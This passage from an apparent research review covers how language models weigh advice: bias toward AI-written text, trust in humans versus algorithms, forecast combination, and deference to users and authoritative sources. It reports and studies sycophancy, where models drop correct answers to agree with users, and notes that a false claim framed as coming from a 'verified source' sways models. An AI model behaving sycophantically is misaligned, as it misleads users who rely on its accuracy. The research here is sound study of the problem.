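Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that models give higher scores to text with lower perplexity, whoever wrote it. Perplexity is lower when a model finds the text more predictable. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, for example, the perplexity is 4. An experimenter could test whether this explains the preference for model-written text by comparing human and model texts that have the same perplexity for the model judging them.

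If models favour text because it is predictable to them, they should show an own-model premium, since a model's own text is usually among the most predictable to it. The premium in the descriptions data is near zero, which counts against this explanation unless the five models find one another's text almost as predictable as their own.

Models may also favour model-written text because it is better. Testing this requires a standard of quality that doesn't depend on the judge, such as the known answer to a question. Żatuchin reports that Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers and found that strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, because those answers were right. Where no such standard exists, researchers rely on human opinion. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), model and human scores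 for unlabelled stories differed on all 11 dimensions of creativity, with the model scores favouring AI-written stories. This could be a bias in the models or a disagreement about what makes a story creative.

### When wording and label have opposite effects

A model can prefer AI-written text but choose it less often when it is labelled as AI-written. Haverals and Martin separated the two effects in a second experiment on literary style, in which 14 models compared Queneau's passages with passages written by each of the same models. The models chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with correct labels and 65.7% with the labels swapped.

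The models chose the AI text 52.8% of the time when the two labelled conditions were averaged to cancel out the effect of the labels, so the wording had a very small effect. Swapping the labels changed the choices by 25.8 points. If the experiment had used only correct labels, the models would have appeared to dislike AI writing, even though they slightly preferred it.

The label affected judgments even when the exercise had a checkable rule. One exercise in the first experiment banned the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. Models chose this version 28.9% of the time when the labels were correct and 63.9% of the time when it was labelled as human-written. People chose it less often when it was labelled as human-written.

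The newer models Popov tested also responded to labels, though less strongly. Putting an AI model's name rather than a human's in the filename lowered the score of AI-written texts by 0.11 to 0.13 points out of ten. On four documents Popov wrote, however, Claude gave higher scores when the filename named an AI model.

Telling a model which model it is can also produce self-preference. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match model names with positive and negative words. GPT-4o showed no preference for its own name when the prompt did not identify it. It favoured "GPT" when told it was ChatGPT, and "Gemini" when told it was Gemini.

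Leaving out the label may not hide the source from current models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that they can tell from a single sample whether a human or an AI wrote it. A model might therefore infer the source from the wording and respond as if the text were labelled. In the descriptions experiment, however, the models chose AI-written text. If they had mainly been responding to inferred authorship, and inferring AI authorship had the same effect as the AI label in the literary experiment, they should have avoided that text.

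### From choosing a text to changing an answer

When a model chooses between two descriptions of the same item, it has no earlier answer and usually neither choice is wrong, so even a slight preference for one style can decide the choice almost every time. When a model receives advice, the answer it would give without the advice also affects its response. A choice rate of 89% therefore doesn't imply that AI-written advice would have a large advantage.

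An older experiment, *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), comes closer because it measured answers. It gave models factual questions with two passages of similar length, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a model. The passages supported different answers, only one of which was right. On one set of questions, GPT-4 answered 91.3% correctly when the passage it had written was right, and 17.7% when the Wikipedia passage was right.

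Some preference for the model's passage was reasonable, since that passage was right in 59.5% of these conflicts. GPT-4's accuracy works out at 61.5%, two percentage points higher than if it had always followed its own passage. The main problem was that GPT-4 could barely distinguish its wrong passages from its right ones.

The models also favoured passages by other models, though usually less than their own. Tan and colleagues attribute the preference partly to model-written passages being more similar to the question. The retrieval system also contributed by cutting Wikipedia articles into pieces, which often left passages incomplete. Part of the apparent preference for AI writing may therefore be a preference for complete passages on the right topic, which a person could write just as well.

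Wording also seems to matter when models judge whether an argument would change someone's mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found that models gave more weight than people did to formatting and to how closely an argument matched the topic, while people were more influenced by new content and assertive language. These differences might favour AI-written advice, but the study did not compare AI-written arguments with human-written ones.

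No published experiment seems to have varied both the true and the stated author of advice and then measured how far a model changed its answer. Satla and Nagaraj varied only the stated author. Guey and Bougault compared how models responded to corrections of their own drafts and of other models' drafts, but they included no drafts by people. The advice in *Human aversion?* consisted only of numbers, so it had no wording to test.

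An experimenter could fill this gap by having people and models argue for the same answers, half of them wrong, and showing each argument to a judge model as human-written, AI-written or unattributed. The judge would answer before and after reading the argument. Comparing human and AI arguments under the same label would measure the effect of wording, and comparing the same argument under different labels would measure the effect of the label. The experiment would also show whether the two effects interact, for example whether an AI label lowers the influence of a casual, personal argument more than that of a polished one.

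## How models use an advisor's record of accuracy

A record of past answers is much more direct evidence of how often an advisor is right than a label or a polished style, which is at best an indirect clue. It also gives experimenters a clear test of whether a judge goes by accuracy, because such a judge should follow the advisor with the better record, whether that advisor is a person or a machine.

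Even a short record can be informative. Suppose one advisor got nine of the last ten cases right and another got five. A judge who started out treating every level of accuracy as equally likely should be about 97% sure that the first advisor is more accurate.

### Ratings and bets in 2024

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson tested whether models share the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found in people. The main experiments, from mid-2024, covered eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, two pairs of Llama models, and Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet.

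The researchers first asked each model to rate, from 1 to 100, how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. The prompt gave no information about how accurate either was. All eight models rated the human experts higher on average, by 5.1 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) to 30.7 points (Llama 3 70B). The gap averaged 21.2 points in the smaller models and 15.7 in the larger ones.

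This gap grew when the prompt called the algorithm an "LLM agent" and shrank when the prompt described an algorithm specialised in the task, such as an autonomous driving algorithm for driving a car. All the models still rated the human expert higher. The experiments on labelled advice don't compare a human with an AI system of similar expertise. These results partly provide that comparison, but they cover only ratings.

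For six of the tasks, Bo and colleagues then showed the models ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. They asked each model to bet $100 on which of the two would get the next case right. In half the trials the human had been right 90% of the time and the algorithm 50%, and in the other half these figures were reversed. A model that always bet on the one with the better record would therefore choose each of them half the time.

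The models chose the algorithm more often than the human on all six tasks. The preference was weakest for diagnosing heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%, and made no clear choice in the remaining trials. It was strongest for predicting student performance, where they chose the algorithm 69.9% of the time. When the human had the better record, the smaller models still chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time.

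Two exceptions were GPT-4 Turbo, which usually picked the better predictor, and Llama 3.1 8B, which seemed to bet at random. But in 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, models were significantly more likely to pick the better predictor when it was the algorithm than when it was the human. The opposite was true in only three. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks with two algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference for either, so the human and algorithm labels probably caused the difference.

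Many of these models bet on the algorithm even though the human expert had the better record and the models had rated the human higher beforehand. The bets would be easier to defend if the models had rated the algorithm higher, since a judge can reasonably back an advisor with a slightly worse record if there were already good reasons to trust that advisor.

### The January 2026 rerun

Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. These newer models made far better bets than the earlier ones. The table shows the probability that a model backs the better predictor on a typical task, calculated from the researchers' regression coefficients.

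| Models | When the human had the better record | When the algorithm had the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The log-odds that a smaller model would correctly back the human when the human was the better predictor rose from −0.78 in 2024 to 2.65 in 2026. When the algorithm was the better predictor, the log-odds of correctly backing it were higher than those for the human by 2.04 in 2024 and by 1.46 in 2026. The 2026 difference is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

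The lean toward algorithms has nearly disappeared when measured in percentage points, but it has shrunk by less than a third in log-odds. The measures differ because models now almost always choose correctly between advisors with 90% and 50% accuracy, so a bias can change few of their choices. The lean could matter more when the advisors' records are close. If a model chose a slightly more accurate human only half the time, a lean of 1.46 in log-odds would lead it to choose an algorithm with the same advantage 81% of the time. This assumes that the lean stays the same size on harder choices, which nobody has tested, and the estimate of 1.46 is also uncertain.

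In 2026, the ratings shifted towards algorithms. All six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict, but only GPT-5 had a statistically significant average gap, which favoured algorithms (p = 0.04). This can happen when a model rates algorithms slightly higher on many tasks and humans much higher on a few, and the newer models still tended to prefer human experts for subjective work. Every 2024 model was more likely to favour the human in its ratings than in its bets, whereas all six 2026 models were more likely to favour the human in their bets.

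The abstract published in July 2026 still describes the 2024 results, in which models rate humans higher but bet on a worse algorithm. The newer models do neither, but the researchers kept the old findings as a snapshot and added the rerun as an appendix.

How long the newer findings will hold is also uncertain. Models probably bet better because they count better, since the task is to tally two short lists, and they are unlikely to get worse at counting. The ratings may change again, since they have no right answer to converge on and have already reversed once in about 18 months. Bo and colleagues suggest that training data may now contain more favourable opinions of AI, but they could not test this. A finding that models "prefer" humans or algorithms should therefore be taken to apply only to the models tested, which in much of the research on labelled advice are from the Llama 3 generation.

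### Combining a human's prediction with a machine's

The judge has to bet on one source, so the bet can't show whether the other had any influence. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha asked GPT-4 to combine two numerical predictions into one. The prompt attributed each prediction to a human, a machine-learning algorithm or an unidentified source. Each pairing of sources ran for 200 rounds. In each round, GPT-4 saw how both predictors had done in the previous round, received their new predictions and gave its own final prediction.

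GPT-4 made no first estimate, so the usual weight of advice doesn't apply. The researchers instead compared how far the final prediction was from each source:

weight of one source = distance from the final prediction to the other source / sum of both distances

If the human predicts 60, the machine predicts 80 and GPT-4's final prediction is 75, the final prediction is 15 from the human's and 5 from the machine's. The machine's weight is 15/20, or 0.75, and the human's is 0.25. A final prediction of 90 would give the same weights, because the distances would be 30 and 10. The formula therefore can't distinguish a compromise from a prediction that overshoots both sources.

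When both sources had similarly large errors, labelling one as human lowered its weight by about 1.5 points out of 100, compared with an unidentified source that had made the same error in the previous round. The machine label lowered it by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The two effects differ by only about 1.3 points, and Feng and colleagues report no test of whether that difference is significant. When both sources had small errors, the human label lowered the weight by 1.2 points.

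These figures may understate GPT-4's preference when it weighed advice from a human against advice from a machine. The two weights in a round always add up to 100, so they average 50 when both sources have the same label, whatever GPT-4 does. Including those rounds in the analysis dilutes any preference GPT-4 showed when the labels differed.

The paper also claims that GPT-4 punishes human errors more severely than machine errors. Its own regression doesn't support this:

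| Source | Weight after an error of zero, compared with an unidentified source | Weight lost per unit of error in the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified | 0 | 0.226 |
| Human | +1.0 | 0.289 |
| Machine | +2.8 | 0.301 |

For each unit of error, GPT-4 reduced the weight it gave to advice by 0.063 points more for the human, and 0.075 points more for the machine, than for an unidentified source. The difference between the human and the machine is well within the margin of error.

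The claim seems to rest on how large a source's error must be before GPT-4 gives it less weight than the unidentified source. The threshold is about 16 units for the human and about 37 for the machine. They differ mainly because the machine starts with more weight, not because GPT-4 penalizes it less for errors. The results fit a small, fairly constant preference for the machine better than they fit a double standard about errors.

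The evidence from sources with unequal errors is weaker than it looks. One of the three sets of results is identical, digit for digit, to the results for sources with similarly small errors, so it adds no evidence. In the other two, the human penalty was 1.6 points when the high-error predictor came first and 2.5 points when it came second. The experiment also used GPT-4, an old model, and no one has published a rerun on newer ones.

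### Why stated trust is a poor guide to weight

GPT-4 also rated its trust in each source in every round. When errors were large, the human label lowered the source's weight but had no clear effect on its trust rating. When errors were small, the human label lowered the rating by 2.4 points and the machine label lowered it by 1.4, but only the human label lowered the weight. The ratings fell as a source's errors grew, but they did not reflect how the labels affected its weight.

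One reason for the mismatch is that a rating describes a single source, while the weight a source should get depends on how it compares with the others. GPT-4 could rate two predictors at 80 each and still have to decide how close its final number should be to each prediction. When the judge has its own answer, the right weight also depends on how accurate that answer is likely to be.

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), Kawada and Kellis tested nine models and found that the more competent a model was on a question, the more reliable a source had to be before consulting it improved the answer. No rule based only on the source was optimal for any of the nine, but such a rule could still be useful. For one kind of source with a reliability of 0.8, always consulting it gave accuracy 0 to 9.5 percentage points below that of the ideal rule, while never consulting it gave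 accuracy 18 to 35 points below.

Ratings and choices may also draw on different information. When models rated cardiologists and algorithms in 2024, they had no record of accuracy, so their answers presumably reflected descriptions of doctors and software in their training data. The betting prompt did include a record. A model could consistently trust cardiologists in general and still bet on a particular algorithm that had done better. But betting on an algorithm that had done worse was unjustified, and the experiment was able to show models doing this only because the researchers controlled the record.

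A difference in ratings can also be too small to affect a decision, which may be why Satla and Nagaraj found that labels affected ratings but not corrections. Another possible cause, which Feng and colleagues suggest without offering evidence, is that developers' safeguards shape how a model answers questions about its trust in humans.

Stated trust still matters when users ask for a model's opinion. A manager who asks a chatbot whether to replace employees with software will read what it says about algorithms but won't see its bets. For such users, the change in ratings between 2024 and 2026 may matter more than the improvement in betting.

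### Forecasts that take a human crowd into account

Forecasting is a useful setting for studying advice because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

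In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament. Each model made a forecast, saw the median forecast of the human participants and then revised its own. GPT-4's average score improved from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median would have done better still, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

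Both models revised their answers more when they started further from the crowd's median, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 between the initial gap and the size of the revision. A model that always moved a fixed fraction of the way would produce a perfect correlation, so these figures don't show good judgment. The models also read in the prompt that research finds crowds hard to beat, which gave them some information about the crowd's general record. The study had no control in which the models revised without seeing the median.

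How much weight a human crowd deserves depends on how accurate it is compared with the models, and the evidence is mixed. In another part of the same paper, the median forecast of twelve models was about as accurate as the human crowd's. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that human traders were more accurate than the models across 208 questions, even when it compared each model with the market price on the date the model's training data ended. A developer can estimate the weights from questions that have already been settled instead of relying on either result.

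Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, took this approach with four open-weight models and 4,974 questions. Each question came with an outside forecast from a prediction market, a crowd or a statistical model. A separate formula combined it with the models' forecasts, using weights learned from earlier results. For a single model, the best weight works out as:

model's weight = (outside error − shared error) / (outside error + model's error − 2 × shared error)

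Here each source's error is its average squared error, and the shared error is the average product of the two sources' errors. If the errors are independent and average zero, the shared error is zero and the formula becomes the inverse-variance rule for numerical advice. Even if a model's squared error is 25% larger than the outside forecast's and their errors correlate at 0.8, the model should get a weight of 0.23, and including it lowers the squared error by 2.4% compared with using the outside forecast alone.

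The real results were similar to this example. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the outside forecast's, yet the combination improved on the outside forecast by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was about as large but could have been due to chance.

Tiwari and colleagues also had the models see the outside forecast before making their own. The average gap between the two forecasts fell from 12.6 percentage points to 7.2. The models' own scores improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but the amount they could add to a combined forecast fell by about half. Moving toward a good advisor therefore helps when the model's answer is final, but if the system will combine the two forecasts, the model contributes more by answering before it sees the advisor's.

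A model's record also predicted which questions it would forecast better than the outside source more accurately than its confidence did. The researchers scored each predictor by the chance that it ranked a question where the model won above one where it lost, so guessing scores 0.5. Past results scored 0.681, while the confidence that models expressed in words scored between 0.463 and 0.501.

Newer models with web search can also fail to improve on a good advisor, such as a prediction market. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gave forecasting systems the current market price on 200 questions and scored them on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. The price alone scored 81.5. Simple systems built on Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 used the price and searched for more evidence, but scored between 79 and 80.4, so they would have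 done slightly better by copying the price. Murphy's own system, which keeps a running summary of its evidence, scored 83.8, but its advantage over the price was not statistically significant.

Models respond less strongly to some other kinds of evidence. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave small models a relevant news headline instead of someone else's forecast. The models often revised their forecasts in the same direction as human forecasters, but by far too little. A probability may be easier to use than a headline because the model doesn't have to work out how much the news should change its forecast.

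### Acting on what a record shows

The simplest way to give a model a record is to summarise it as a percentage. The latitude experiment did this for an AI advisor and found that Gemma overreacted to opposing advice. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, varied the stated accuracy from 0% to 100% on questions with four options. If an advisor is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, Bayes' rule gives the change in log-odds for the option the advisor recommends:

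change in log-odds = ln(3r / (1 − r))

An advisor with 25% accuracy is guessing, so its recommendation should not change the log-odds of the recommended option. Below 25%, a recommendation is evidence against the option. Raising the accuracy from 5% to 95% should raise the log-odds by 5.89, but it raised them by only 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved toward the recommended option even when the prompt said that the advisor was right 25% of the time or less. They did move away from an option when a professor said that the answer was "not" that one, so they were capable of doing so. These very small models therefore mostly reacted to which option the advisor named and made little use of the percentage, much as Hu and Qu's models reacted to assertions with no speaker.

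People don't always use a record well either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got feedback on the right answers relied more on a helpful language model than on an unhelpful one. Without that feedback, participants made no significant adjustment. When the advisors were people, participants didn't adjust in the same way, even with feedback.

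Larger recent models are much better at interpreting an advisor's record, and they tend to make their mistakes when deciding how to act on it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests models in 324 scenarios, in each of which a model works with imperfect partners over three rounds. Depending on the scenario, the model can rely on a partner, check the work, offer help or take over in each round. Every option has a stated cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each point. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in all three rounds in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models ranged from 56.5% (Qwen3.8 27B) to 81.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash).

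To isolate the effect of the record, Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of situations that differed only in what had happened earlier or in how the partner's performance worked. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice in exactly the pairs where it should have, but it made the best choice in both situations in only 86.1% of pairs. In one pair, the cheapest plan was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance-based one after a failure. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly chose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they paid for too much both times, choosing the performance-based contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

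Some models also paid to test a partner before starting work when the test cost more than it was worth. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 29 of 32 such scenarios and Gemini in 26. In 17 of the 32, no available test could have lowered later costs, even if it had been free.

The same models could miss chances to learn about an adviser that would lower their total cost. In one scenario, a model could either follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both had a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 against 1.860), but it would reveal only that at least one route had worked. Following a single adviser would reveal whether that adviser was right, which improved later choices and cut the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Across 15 scenarios with this trade-off, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the more informative option every time, Claude Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku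 4.5 never. When seven of these scenarios offered the information as a separate audit instead, Claude Sonnet 5 bought it every time.

The scenarios give exact probabilities and costs, which are rarely stated exactly in real work, and each model played each scenario only once. The experiment also didn't compare human partners with AI partners that had the same record, so it can't show whether the lean toward algorithms that remained in January 2026 affects whom these newer models rely on.

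Outside such experiments, a model usually has no record of an advisor's accuracy unless the developer saves one. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a memory that estimates how reliable each advisor is in a given context. A single score per advisor would not be enough, because which of the six advisor models was most accurate depended strongly on the task.

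## How a user's correction differs from an outside source's

The person correcting a model is usually its user, and the model seldom has a record of how often that user is right. Users have one advantage over a friend, a textbook or another AI system mentioned in the prompt, because developers train chatbots partly on whether people approve of their replies. That training could lead a model to give a user's claim more weight than the evidence deserves, which researchers call sycophancy.

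### How training on approval could favour users

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, and then train the language model to write replies that score highly. If the people comparing replies tend to prefer ones that agree with a user's mistaken claim, the reward model will score those replies above ones that correct the claim.

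Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a preference changes the trained model. In the standard version of this training, the ideal result is:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how strongly the training favours reward over staying close to the original model. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting reply, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.72, which raises the rate from 30% to 54%. If the model knows the subject well and agrees only 1% of the time, the rate rises to just 2.7%. Training on approval should therefore do the most harm where the model was unsure before training.

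In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting replies overlap, so the general condition compares averages. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies have a higher average value of exp(β × reward) than correcting ones. When training is gentle, this is roughly a comparison of their average rewards. When it is strong, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make agreement more common, even if correcting replies score higher on average. In the experiments, rewards often favoured agreement. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies, just large enough to stop training from making agreement with false claims more common.

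This mechanism favours whoever is in the user role, which could be another program, and gives no direct advantage to a person the user merely quotes. General trust in humans would benefit the user and the quoted person about equally. Comparing how a model responds to a claim from the user and to the same claim from someone else can therefore distinguish this mechanism from general trust in humans.

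### First-person and third-person claims

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters each on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. They added a wrong opinion from the user to each question, such as "I believe the right answer is B", and the models gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. When the researchers attributed the opinion to someone else ("they believe"), every model agreed with it less often, by an average of 13.6 percentage points.

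Changing "I" to "they" changes the source of the correction from the user to someone the user mentions. If training on approval favours users, that would help explain the gap between the two, but it can't be the only cause, because OPT, Falcon and Pythia showed the gap too. These three of the seven models are base models, which learned to predict text without any training on human ratings.

Whether users introduced themselves as beginners or experts made almost no difference, changing agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal activations were also very similar across levels of claimed expertise, which suggests that the model barely represented the claim. Expert labels had a strong effect in other experiments. The difference might be because the models here were small and old, or because the users were vouching for themselves.

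### The same challenge as a rebuttal or a comparison

If models give extra weight to a user's disagreement, they should resist the same argument better when no user is making it. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested this with eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. They collected questions on which two models disagreed and the first was right about half the time. They then showed the first model the second model's answer, either as the user's next message or alongside its own answer with a request to choose the more accurate one.

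| How the challenge reached the model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| User's message with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| User's message with half the reasoning removed | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| User's message with only an answer to assess | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

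Seven of the eight models adopted the challenging answer more often when it came in a user's message than when both answers were shown side by side; GPT-4o mini did the opposite. The challenge's position could contribute to the seven models' higher rate, since a follow-up message is always the last thing the model reads. Attachment to their own answers can't explain it, because that should make models less likely to switch when their original answer appears as their own earlier turn.

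Moving from the comparison to the conversation raised the share of right answers abandoned by 14 percentage points and the share of wrong answers corrected by only 11, so the extra changes were not selective. By the break-even rule for revision, even the comparison would lower accuracy if the model was right more than about 64% of the time when challenged. For "The answer should be C", the limit is about 55%.

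That short sentence influenced models much more than a full argument did. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive style, but the formal messages, unlike the casual ones, also included a request to assess the challenge and take the model's earlier analysis into account. A model could also treat "The answer should be C" as an instruction about what to write. If so, part of the 84.5% overall adoption rate reflects compliance rather than a change of judgment.

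### A verified source against a user

Kumar and Chopra compared the influence of users with that of an outside authority in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (September 2026). They asked eight models trivia questions and added a note endorsing a particular wrong answer. One version of the note began "According to the verified source", and in the other the user said "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". The models answered in their own words.

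The verified source changed 45% to 88% of initially right answers in seven of the eight models. The table shows how much each note raised the share of wrong answers on the same 1,024 questions.

| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +79.3 points | +20.8 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 points | +15.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 points | −3.1 points |
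| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 points | −1.4 points |

The other three models distinguished less between users and sources. The user's effect was 85% as large as the source's in Qwen3.5 and 75% in OLMo 3.1, and the two effects were about equal in OLMo 2. Neither affected Gemini 3.1 Pro, so strong deference to sources is common but not inevitable.

A judge who cared only about accuracy would also favour the source, because "verified" suggests that someone has checked the answer, while "pretty sure" expresses some doubt. These results therefore don't mean that models treat users unfairly. In the five open-weight models, the source's influence depended on how authoritative it sounded, and hedged suggestions had the least effect. The results do show that a model can resist users almost completely and still accept a false claim from a document, which matters for systems that search the web before answering.

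### Whether the two kinds of deference share a mechanism

To investigate whether the same process handles users and sources, Kumar and Chopra recorded the open-weight models' internal activations on questions with no endorsement, with a source endorsing a wrong answer, and with a user endorsing the same wrong answer. They subtracted the average activations without an endorsement from the average with the source's endorsement to get a "source direction", the typical change in activations that the source's endorsement causes. They found a "user direction" in the same way.

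They then reran the models, removing the part of the activations that lay along one of these directions. If a single process handled both kinds of deference, removing either direction should reduce both by similar amounts.

| Model | Direction removed | Change in deference to the source | Change in deference to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |
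| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 points | +8.4 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 points | −16.1 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 points | −37.2 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 points | −33.8 points |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the user direction mainly affected deference to users, and removing the source direction mainly affected deference to the source. The separation was only partial in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source direction reduced deference to users slightly more than removing the user direction did. In OLMo 2, removing a direction linked to the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to the source as much as removing the source direction did, so the researchers drew no conclusion from that model.

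In a more limited test that left most of the activations unchanged, Kumar and Chopra isolated the difference between the activations for "The speaker is a verified expert source" and "The speaker is the user", then removed the part common to both. Shifting the activations toward the user made models less likely to follow the source, and shifting them toward the source made models more likely to follow the user. With the prompt unchanged, the first shift closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two speakers' influence. The two descriptions differ in reliability as well as identity, so the shift may have changed how trustworthy the speaker seemed rather than who the speaker was.

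The two kinds of deference also have a lot in common. The source and user directions were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The researchers also took a direction based on source endorsements in trivia questions and added it to conversations in which a user kept repeating a false claim. The share of conversations in which the model gave in rose from 39% to 91% for GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% for Qwen3.5. The rises in three other models were smaller and could be due to chance. One interpretation is that a large shared part of the activations represents that someone has endorsed an answer, and a smaller part depends on who did.

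### Sycophancy as ordinary updating

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (October 2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models revise their answers in response to claims from many sources, and that sycophancy is a case of giving one such claim too much weight. They gave hard multiple-choice questions to Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). They then took the questions each model had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option, and varied who made the claim.

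Experts, reference works and groups of agreeing sources all had more influence than the user, but the user had more influence than "someone else" or a friend with no stated expertise. The user's advantage over an ordinary person is consistent with the gap between first-person and third-person claims, and it persists in much newer models.

The researchers also told the models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models correctly followed it more often as the figure rose. If a question has ten options and the source's mistakes are random, the log-odds of the suggested answer should rise by 0.81, 2.20 and 4.39 at these three accuracies. A model that spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other options should switch only if the source's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its original answer, so a source that is right 20% of the time should almost never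 change an answer.

In another test, the user and an outside source supported different wrong answers in the same prompt. For example, a university professor might say D while the user believed F. The researchers swapped the two answers and varied the order in which they appeared. When models changed their answer, they sided with the source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. If models changed their answers only to please the user, they would have sided with the user more often. But the sources sounded more reliable than the user, so the test doesn't show which one models would follow if both seemed equally reliable.

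A model might also agree with a user it judges to be wrong in order to please them. To test this, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and in both cases that only factual correctness would count. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, and separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer. This counts against the idea that models tailor their answers to an audience. It is weaker evidence against the idea that training on approval causes the agreement, because such training could create a habit of agreeing that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

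### The cost of resisting users

A model can defer less to users without being better at judging claims. On a mix of questions that models had first answered rightly and wrongly, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus would do better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it made little distinction between an unsupported opinion and a reliable source. Sonnet distinguished between them more clearly but gave the user far too much influence.

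Instructions that tried to reduce sycophancy by warning models only about agreeing with users also made them less willing to accept suggestions from reliable sources. Across the frontier models, the reduction in sycophancy and the reduction in willingness to accept these suggestions had a correlation of 0.87.

To test whether this link comes from shared parts of the network, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad identified 1,000 weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that seemed to support sycophancy in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They chose the weights using only examples of users swaying the model, and left out weights that were important for ordinary answers. After they set the chosen weights to zero, the rate at which Llama gave in to users fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Zeroing random weights of similar size had almost no effect, and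 the models' general abilities stayed largely intact.

The models also became less responsive to reliable sources, including when those sources were right. In Llama, a correct claim from a reliable source had raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.14, but afterwards by only 2.86. When the researchers repeated the selection using examples of reliable sources instead of users, 39% of the chosen weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with new examples reproduced 85% and 70%, so the overlap is a little under half of what we would expect if the two behaviours used the same weights.

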